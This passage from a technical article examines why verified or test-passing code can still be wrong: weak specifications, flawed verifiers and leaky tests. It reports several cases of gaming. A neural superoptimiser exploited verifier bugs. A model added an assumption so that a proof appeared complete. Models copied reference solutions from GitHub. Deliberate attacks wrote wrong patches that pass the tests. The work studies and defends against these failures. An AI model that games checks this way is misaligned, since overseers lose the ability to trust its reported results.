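| LeetCode (28) | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| HumanEval (68) | 19 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| All (309) | 197 | 213 | 214 | 229 |

The paper's main claim is that ExVerus solves 38% more tasks than AutoVerus on average across all models and benchmarks. But AutoVerus was built for an older version of Verus and performs worse on the current one, so plain retries are a fairer comparison. With Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus solved about 8% more tasks than plain retries, and half of the extra tasks came from HumanEval. The reduced version did no better than plain retries, so counterexamples helped this model only when combined with the checks and repair steps.

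One counterexample was nearly as useful as ten. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues took 187 proofs that each had one faulty invariant and allowed ExVerus one repair per proof. It fixed 106 when given ten counterexamples and 100 when given one.

### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that language models should supply proofs with their programs. Leading models now pass nearly all the tests in some benchmarks, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a program is correct.

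To show that proofs could work for ordinary software, they examined six bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. The projects' own tests had missed all six. One was in a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, that should list the rearrangements of a sequence in which no element keeps its place. The faulty code compared each rearrangement with the sorted sequence instead of the original, so for the sequence (1, 0) it accepted (1, 0) itself, even though both elements keep their places. A short Lean specification rules out the faulty code and accepts the corrected version.

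These examples show that a specification can separate wrong code from right code where the tests did not. They are weaker evidence that a specification would have prevented the bugs, because the researchers wrote each specification from a report of the bug. The researchers also chose these six examples for clarity from about twenty attempts.

Specifications are scarce because they take time to write. For CLEVER, Thakur and colleagues took an average of 25 minutes to write each one and 15 minutes to review it, or about 107 hours for all 161. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that each specification can be reused to test every later model. That is a good reason to spend the time, but the errors in half of CLEVER's specifications suggest that 40 minutes is too little, even for short functions.

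Cost has become a weaker objection to requiring proofs, at least for small programs. Yao estimates that, at list prices, GPT-5.4's run with 10 calls per task cost $65 for 423 tasks, or about 25 cents for each task it solved. The real cost was somewhat higher, because the estimate treats repeated text in the conversation as free. Code that spans many files, has mutable state or runs in parallel is harder to verify, and Amrollahi and colleagues say much of the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet.

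The saturation of test benchmarks is also a somewhat weaker argument for proofs now, because proof benchmarks can saturate too. GPT-5.4 scores 96.3% on Verina, so that benchmark can hardly separate the strongest models either. The case for proofs now depends more on the guarantee they give than on their usefulness for ranking models.

Better tests take fewer resources than proofs, and they remain useful when a proof is required. On VeriBench, they rejected 61 of the 121 programs by Opus 4.6 that had passed the type checker, before the model attempted any proofs. STOKE also tests programs before trying to verify them. Amrollahi and colleagues propose that benchmarks keep their tests, add tasks that require proofs, and publish the share of prover-limited programs next to each model's accuracy.

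## What can still be wrong with a program that has been verified?

A verifier checks a program against a specification, which may differ from what the user wanted. If the specification leaves out part of the task, it is only a proxy for the task, and a wrong program can satisfy the specification on every permitted input. The verifier's model of the machine that runs the program may also be wrong.

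### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A sound verifier correctly accepts the program, even though it does not sort its input.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but a list of zeros still passes. Also requiring both lists to contain the same values isn't enough, because a program could turn (2, 1, 1) into (1, 2, 2). The output has to be a permutation of the input, which means every value occurs equally often in both. Only one permutation of a list of numbers is in order, so the repaired specification allows exactly one output for each input.

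A search is likely to find gaps like this in a specification. A program that returns an empty list is shorter and faster than one that sorts, so a search for the shortest or fastest verified program would select it.

A precondition that is too narrow also lets wrong programs pass verification. "Add, then halve" meets a specification that permits only inputs below 128. In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition. For example, a programmer who wants a strictly increasing list might require a[i] < a[j] for all positions i and j but forget to say that i must come before j. When i and j are the same position, this requires a number to be smaller than itself, so no list with any elements satisfies it. If the precondition also excludes the empty list, a program that always returns 7 meets the specification, because no permitted input exists for it to fail on.

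*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls such a specification vacuous. The paper calls a specification strong if it permits at least one input and allows exactly one output for each permitted input, weak if it allows several outputs for some input, and infeasible if it allows no output for some permitted input. No program can meet an infeasible specification, so a sound verifier rejects every attempt.

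A weak specification is sometimes all the user needs. For instance, someone sorting records by date may not care about the order of records with the same date. A strong specification can still be wrong, for example if it requires an average to be rounded up when the user wants it rounded down.

### How often are specifications too weak?

Silva and colleagues built a tool that looks for proof that a Dafny specification is strong or weak. To show that it is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the function twice on the same input, and Dafny tries to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the function's specification for this, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows a single output for each input. To show that a specification is weak, the tool changes the original program and looks for a version that still passes verification but gives a different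 result on some permitted input.

One specification in the data was for a function that counts the rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. It required only that the answer be zero or more, so a program that always returns 0 passes verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

The data came from two collections of benchmark problems. In the first, a language model wrote the specifications and their labels. Among files with a single function, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70%) were weak. In the second, people assigned the labels, and 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong (10%) were weak. The 70% figure is a poor guide to other software because the model's labels recorded which step of the generation process produced each specification, rather than an assessment of its strength.

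Many of the gaps were as large as the one in the sorting example. Silva and colleagues could expose about 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications just by replacing the whole program with one that returns default values, such as 0.

Specifications of large systems have gaps too. Silva and colleagues recount that the specification of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. A tool called IronSpec later found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

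Some generated programs have no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler then translates into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for HumanEval tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The programs did contain examples of correct results, but as statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny still proved other properties, such as termination, but for most programs it proved nothing general about the answer.

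Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or the translation into Rust rather than from specification errors.

A model that sees the program before it writes the specification may copy the program's mistakes. For example, if the program adds and then halves, the model might specify that the sum wraps around at 256, and the wrong program would pass. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of programming tasks along with C programs, 500 correct and 903 wrong. For some of the wrong programs, the models wrote specifications that were too weak or that described the faulty behaviour, so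 verification succeeded. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve the problem.

People also make mistakes in specifications. Of the 80 faulty human-written specifications that Sosso and colleagues found in CLEVER, 48 expressed the condition incorrectly in Lean. The most common error of this kind was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For an empty list, for example, no result satisfies "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element", while any result satisfies "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element".

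### Testing the specification

Tests can expose errors in a specification before anyone tries to prove a program correct. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of test and illustrates them with a function that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Kind of test | Example | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
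| Valid input, which the precondition should accept | (10, 20, 20, 20, 30) | The precondition requires strictly increasing numbers |
| Invalid input, which it should reject | (3, 2, 3) | The precondition doesn't require a sorted list |
| Right output, which the postcondition should accept | −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | The postcondition doesn't allow for a missing number |
| Wrong output, which it should reject | Position 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | The postcondition accepts any position of the number |

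Agarwal and colleagues applied such tests to specifications that language models had written for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The tests included inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51% to 58%, and open-source models for 21% to 26%. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

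Tests of a specification cover only a sample of cases, so a faulty specification can pass them all. Measured success rates fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added more tests with greater variety. Testing specifications still has an advantage over testing programs alone, because a specification that passes may then support a proof for every permitted input.

Test cases can also expose a weak postcondition after a program has passed verification. For example, if the specification requires only that the output be ordered, a verifier cannot use it to prove that sorting (2, 1) gives (1, 2). *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that test assertions consistently revealed weak postconditions in a set of 110 Dafny programs, including some that had passed verification.

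CLEVER requires a stricter check, a proof that the new specification is equivalent to a trusted reference. This works only if the reference is right. It also fails when a description has two reasonable readings and the new specification follows one while the reference follows the other. Sosso and colleagues found this on 13 tasks.

CLEVER's equivalence proof can also accept two unrelated specifications if no program can meet either. The proof shows that every program which meets one specification for all inputs also meets the other, and vice versa, which is trivially true when no such program exists. For example, a specification that requires a number larger than itself would count as equivalent to one that requires a number that is both odd and even. Claude Opus 4.6 completed two such empty proofs during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input,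 or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

Trying to prove programs correct is a less reliable way to find faulty specifications. In the same audit, it exposed only about half of CLEVER's faulty reference specifications. For most of the rest, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty specification.

### Fixing the specification and checking for assumptions

A system that rewards successful verification also has to prevent the program's author from changing the task. The verifier may report success even if the author has added a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, or has assumed the hardest step in a proof instead of proving it.

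The remedy is to set the specification in advance and audit every submission. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. It allows extra assertions inside the program, because the verifier has to prove them, but rejects extra preconditions. A submission that fails the audit gets a penalty even if the verifier accepts it. With this penalty in training, audit failures fell to near zero on two tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third.

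In one case, the model recognized that the original specification was infeasible and added an assumption, after which the verifier reported that everything was proved. The *Vero* benchmark lets an agent instead submit a machine-checked proof that no program meets a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs revealed errors in the benchmark's own tasks.

### Errors in the verifier's model of the machine

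Even with the right specification, verification relies on a mathematical model of the machine. If the model is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real program.

In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to write faster versions of x86-64 machine code taken from open-source projects. They ran each candidate on tests and checked it with two solver-based verifiers, one from STOKE and one from later research. During training, if a candidate passed all these checks and had a lower estimated running time than the compiler's version, it replaced that version in the training data, and the network then learned from it.

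The network learned to exploit gaps in the tests and bugs in the verifiers. One original function checks whether an email message has ended by looking for a dot followed by a line-break character. The network's version deleted the check of the second character, so it always returned 0, yet both verifiers accepted it as equivalent. The researchers then removed the jump instruction from the shortened program, which didn't change the program's behavior. Both verifiers now correctly reported a difference from the original, so the error was in how they handled branches.

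Random tests rarely catch this kind of error. If the two characters are random bytes, the original function returns 1 only once in 32,768 cases, so 1,000 tests would miss the error 97% of the time. The second verifier also misses it when it makes the same mistake as the first.

Shypula and colleagues therefore added a manual check. On a test set of 3,129 functions, 8.3% of the network's programs beat the compiler's version and passed all the automatic checks, but only 5.9% also passed the manual one. People rejected more than a quarter of the programs that both verifiers had accepted. A more standard training method produced far fewer improvements, but all of them passed the manual check.

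A rare bug in a verifier may do little harm when people write the programs, because few of their programs trigger it. A search for faster programs is more likely to exploit the bug, because deleting necessary code makes a program faster. Shypula and colleagues also added accepted programs to the training data, which taught the network to repeat the exploit on other functions.

### Which errors can a simplification cause?

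Verifiers often use a simplified model of the program because an exact one would be too slow. The resulting errors depend on whether the model includes behaviour that the real program can't have or leaves out behaviour that it can have.

STOKE treats multiplication as an unknown function, so its check also covers functions that the processor never computes. This can make STOKE reject a correct program, but not accept a wrong one.

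A verifier that limits the number of passes through a loop can miss errors that appear only after more passes. Shypula and colleagues set their verifiers to check at most four. Suppose a function adds up a list and a candidate adds only the first four numbers. The two agree on every list of up to four numbers, so a check with this limit accepts the candidate, but for (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) the candidate returns 4 instead of 5. If the precondition allows at most four numbers, the same check is exact.

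| Simplification | What the model does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication as an unknown function | Includes impossible behaviour | Rejects a correct program |
| A loop invariant that is true but too weak | Includes impossible behaviour | Rejects a correct program |
| At most four passes through a loop | Leaves out real behaviour | Accepts a wrong program |
| Machine words as unlimited integers | Replaces real behaviour with different behaviour | Either |

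Some simplifications in a verifier's model of a program are safe only for certain programs. Schkufza and colleagues assume that code reaches the stack, an area of memory for temporary values, only at fixed distances from one pointer. If a program also reached the stack in another way, the model could represent one memory location as two, and the verifier could miss an error.

In a synthesis system, a simplification that accepts wrong programs is much more dangerous than one that rejects correct programs, because the search may find those wrong programs.

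### Why no verifier can accept every correct program

Even the best verifier will fail to prove some correct programs correct. Rice's theorem (1953) covers properties of what a program computes, such as whether it returns the right answer on every input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For any program Q, we can write a second program, P, that takes a number n and runs Q for n steps. P returns 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The specification requires P to return 0 for every n, so P is correct exactly when Q never stops.

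No sound verifier can accept every correct program, even with unlimited time. For any program Q, we can write a program P that is correct exactly when Q never stops. If such a verifier existed, someone could run Q while the verifier checked P. Either Q would stop or the verifier would accept P, which would settle whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program.

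The theorem doesn't rule out a sound verifier. A verifier that rejects every program is sound but useless. A useful one accepts a program only when given a valid proof that the program is correct, so it will reject some correct programs. The theorem also doesn't apply to a function with finitely many inputs and a limit on its running time, such as the 8-bit average, where testing every pair of inputs always gives the right verdict.

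This limit matters less for synthesis than it may seem, because the system needs only one program that it can prove correct. It can discard candidates it can't prove correct and search for one with an easier proof, although the discarded programs may include the fastest one.

### What the specification leaves out

Most specifications describe only the result. A program that sorts a list by trying every possible order until it finds the right one would meet the repaired sorting specification. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so sorting them could take decades even at a billion orders a second. Specifications usually leave out memory use too. STOKE's definition of equivalence also does not cover hardware exceptions, which are errors the processor reports while a program runs.

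A verified program can still be slow if its specification doesn't limit running time. Liu proved such a limit for Shellsort, but superoptimisers instead rank verified programs by estimated or measured speed. Shypula and colleagues added together two estimates, STOKE's and one that counted only the instructions that ran on randomly generated tests. If those tests seldom reach a slow part of the program, the second estimate will be too low.

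Even if every candidate program has a proof of correctness, choosing the fastest one still depends on a proxy score. The optimiser's curse applies to that score too, so the chosen program may be slower than the one it replaced, although its answers are still correct.

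## What can be done when no exact check is available?

Without a formal specification or a proof, a search must accept programs based on sampled tests. Several measures reduce the risk, and each addresses a different failure.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | Too few inputs | Errors on inputs that the source of tests never produces |
| Tests aimed at known wrong programs | A known gap in the tests | Gaps nobody has found |
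| Fuzzing the evaluator | Faults in the scoring code | Wrong answers the fuzzer doesn't generate |
| Held-out tests | A score inflated by selection | Gaps that both sets of tests share |
| Re-running the winner under an independent check | Exploits of one particular evaluator | Errors that both checks share |
| Declining to return a program | Too little evidence that the program is correct | Wrong programs with good evidence |

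### How many tasks accept a wrong program?

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two collections of tasks from real software projects. Each task requires a patch, which is accepted if it passes the task's tests. Rajan used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches meant to be wrong but still pass the tests. At least one patch passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (reported as 28.5%) and on 4 of 16 R2E-Gym tasks (25%).

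A later version of the paper lowers the first figure to 22.4% (11 of 49), because the only patches that passed on three of the 14 tasks were the correct fix. The remaining patches behave differently from the reference patch on some input, but some may still be valid. A person who read them found wrong patches on 8 tasks. Patches for only 4 tasks differed from the reference on an input that the task description covers. Rajan had not stored the R2E-Gym patches, so the 25% relies on the model's own account of what each patch did.

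The rate also depends on the attacker. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, was shown part of the correct patch and found passing patches that differed from the reference for 28 of the 49 tasks (57%). Without that help, its rate was 32%. All 49 tasks come from two projects, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

Models that try to solve the tasks exploit weak tests much less often than deliberate attacks do. On another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Other language models judged the patches and left 15 undecided, so the true number may be higher. A long search could come closer to the attacks' success rate because it tries many more programs and keeps whatever scores best.

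### Tests aimed at known wrong programs

When someone finds a wrong program that passes all the existing tests, they can add a test that it fails. This resembles counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), except that no verifier can confirm that all wrong programs have been ruled out.

A useful new test must pass on a correct program and fail on the wrong one. Rajan found that language models often write tests that fail on correct programs. Of 105 tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. One test assumed that a function for encoding HTML characters decodes them. Another model judged the tests by reading them and concluded in one run that they had repaired 7 of 8 tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

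Rajan later ran every new test on both programs before accepting it. This produced working tests against 290 of the 324 wrong patches from another training collection.

Even after a large repair effort, a benchmark's tests can still accept wrong patches. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of a benchmark's 731 tasks for engineers to revise. When Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, 23 still accepted a wrong patch. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked up the 16 tested queries in a table. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Tests that generate new inputs on every run would probably catch both.

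### What do stricter tests cost?

Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this while preparing programming-contest problems to train models that write fast code. A language model wrote small programs that generate test inputs, and human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs. The system kept a batch of 15 tests only if at least two human solutions agreed on every output.

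They then ran human solutions, labelled correct or incorrect, on the original tests and on the enlarged set. The table gives the results for 257 problems.

| Measure | Original tests | Enlarged tests |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect solutions that pass, average | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Problems where more than 5% of incorrect solutions pass | 81 | 27 |
| Correct solutions that pass, average | 99.99% | 89.98% |

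This tradeoff can be worthwhile in a search. Suppose 30% of the generated programs are correct and these average rates apply. About 84% of the programs that pass the original tests are correct, compared with about 95% of those that pass the enlarged tests. The share of programs that pass falls from 36% to 28%, so the search needs about a quarter more attempts to find a passing program.

But the losses were uneven across problems. The enlarged tests rejected no additional correct solutions on 121 problems, but rejected more than half of the correct solutions on 20. On problems like those 20, the only programs a search finds that pass the tests may be wrong.

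The drop from 99.99% to 89.98% also overstates the harm, because solutions were labelled correct if they passed the original tests, and some of them had real bugs. Others failed because a generated input broke the problem's rules or took too long to process, or because the problem allowed several right answers and the test expected one. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed tests that too many correct solutions failed. They also dropped problems whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of the correct solutions or accepted too many incorrect ones. This stage reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061. They warn that such filtering can favour easy problems, where the original tests were already adequate.

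Human-written tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* explains that the tests require particular implementation details or check functions that the task doesn't mention. The article applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, but the audit shows only that at least about 16% of all the problems (59.4% of 27.6%) have such tests, because OpenAI chose problems where faults were likely.

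A broader audit, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), found even more such tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding models. Two language models looked for test conditions that might reject a correct patch. For each one, they wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in that detail, then ran the tests on it. They concluded that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) had tests that reject a correct patch, and both models agreed on 963.

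The repair kept almost all the tests unchanged and added the missing requirement to the task description. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed both a second audit and a check that the new text didn't give away the solution.

### Fuzzing the evaluator

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing the evaluator before a search or training run begins. This means running the evaluator on many generated answers that should fail, to find errors in the evaluator.

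Ray built evaluators with deliberate faults and compared them with stricter versions. One faulty evaluator for small Python tasks ran only tests visible to the program's author and accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. It accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. In all 200 trials on faulty evaluators of arithmetic answers and of structured commands to software tools, a simple search found an exploit within four attempts. Ray planted the faults and designed wrong answers to match them, so these rates don't show how common such faults are.

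An evaluator can also have a low false-positive rate because it can't parse the answers. In a test of existing tools, one checker accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but it had failed to parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends also reporting how many answers an evaluator could parse and how many it accepted.

Rajan fuzzed the graders for 40 scientific computing tasks by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Five graders accepted a clearly wrong result. One gave full marks to tables in which every location was "not a number", because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value. Language models that attacked the same tasks by writing programs had exploited none of these five faults.

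### Does training on weak tests make a model worse?

Rajan's audit measured which wrong programs the tests accept, but not what happens when those tests are used to train a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in an experiment whose main analysis was fixed in advance. Two groups of training runs used the same model, the same 250 MBPP tasks and the same amount of computation. One group rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+.

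In each training step, the model wrote groups of eight programs for a task, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The main experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and included five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang repeated the design with small models from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families.

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted well where false rewards would occur. On tasks it marked as weak, 45.9% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Half of the false rewards came from 18 tasks, so a developer could repair those first.

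Failing the extra tests did not always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 such failures from the Qwen runs and confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.6% of them. The other failures had causes such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The confirmed share was 45.4% for DeepSeek-Coder and 62.8% for Llama, though Zhang audited the Llama cases less thoroughly.

The weak tests inflated training rewards by 8.37 percentage points. But on 292 tasks not used in training, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained on the weak tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74 points, well within the limit of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. Training improved the models by only about 2 points, however, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the benefit.

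Zhang suggests that the weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made before training. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of false rewards didn't grow during training. Correct programs and wrong programs that pass the tests also earn the same reward within a group, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, however, every passing program was wrong, so training favoured only wrong programs.

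False rewards did not grow either when training was doubled to 800 steps in the two smaller families, although a moderate increase could have gone undetected in the Llama runs. Results might differ with larger models, longer tasks or much longer training. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments in which deliberately introduced, systematic false positives led to anything from an early plateau to a collapse in performance.

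Zhang's result is compatible with the exploits that Oved and colleagues found in long evolutionary searches. Zhang measured the average quality of a model's programs after training with a pass-or-fail reward, where an exploit receives no more reward than a correct program. The transaction-scheduling exploit, however, scored far higher than any complete schedule. One such exploit among thousands of candidates can determine the outcome of a search but would hardly change an average.

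### Held-out tests

After the search ends, the winning program can be run on held-out tests, which the search never used. The choice of winner didn't depend on these tests, so the earlier bound for a single candidate applies. A program with an error rate of 0.01 has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 random tests.

This advantage disappears if the results influence which program is chosen. Suppose a team tries the next-best program whenever one fails the held-out tests. If it has 20 programs, each with an error rate of 0.01 and unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes 300 tests rises to about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take about 600 tests. The same problem arises if the team runs several searches and keeps the program with the best held-out score, or repairs a program after seeing which held-out tests it failed. In each case, the team needs new tests for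 the final program.

Publishing tests and solutions can have a similar effect. The Decoder reports OpenAI's finding that three leading models could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes from memory. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a more direct leak, in which a model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that counted as solved. Only 237 of those tasks still counted as solved after the developers blocked access to GitHub.

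Held-out tests correct for selection but not for poor coverage, so they should include kinds of input that the search's own tests lack.

### Checking the winner again

An independent check can catch a program that exploits one evaluator. Oved and colleagues, for example, re-ran winning schedules and counted the transactions. The check should differ from the evaluator in the parts a program might exploit.

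Rajan describes a task in which a program had to encode data and later decode it. A wrong version kept part of the information in memory, so decoding worked only in the process that had done the encoding. Running the two steps in separate processes would expose the error. In another task Rajan describes, the grader generated its hidden text from a fixed random seed, and a wrong program regenerated that text instead of decoding it. A new seed would defeat this exploit.

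A language model can also review the winning program, but its judgement is more reliable on some programs than on others. In a separate, exploratory part of the study, Zhang measured how often a model rated a random wrong program as more suspicious than a random correct one when both had passed the original tests. Guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 89% on programs from a small model but only 62% on programs it had written itself. A second model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as poorly on DeepSeek's programs, so there is no clear sign that DeepSeek favoured its own work. Stronger models' wrong programs may be harder to recognise. The comparison covers only two judges and one benchmark.

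### Declining to return a program

Returning nothing can be better than risking a wrong program, as the penalties in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment showed. If a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one −L, and no program 0, returning a program is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L). For L = 4, this is 80%. In the earlier example, 75% of passing programs were correct, so returning one would be worth 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 on average, which is worse than returning nothing.

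It is hard to estimate how likely an accepted program is to be wrong. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for programming contests that gives each program a risk score and accepts it only if the score is below a threshold. The developers set the threshold using a separate set of problems with hidden tests. For each possible threshold, they count how many accepted programs fail these tests and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true failure rate. They choose the highest threshold that keeps this limit below a target, such as 10%. If no threshold does so, the system accepts nothing.

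Trying several versions of the system requires stronger evidence, for the same reason that testing many candidates does. If n accepted programs contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − η^(1/n), where η is the permitted chance that the limit is too low. For one version with a single attempt per problem and η = 0.025, bringing the limit below 10% requires 36 accepted programs without a failure. Wang and colleagues compare five versions with up to five attempts each, so they divide η by 25. Each version then needs 66 accepted programs without a failure at each attempt. They fix the list of versions in advance and freeze every setting before the final test.

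The resulting limit applies to the average over new problems from the same source, not to individual programs. A program is considered correct if it passes the hidden tests, so the limit doesn't account for errors those tests miss.
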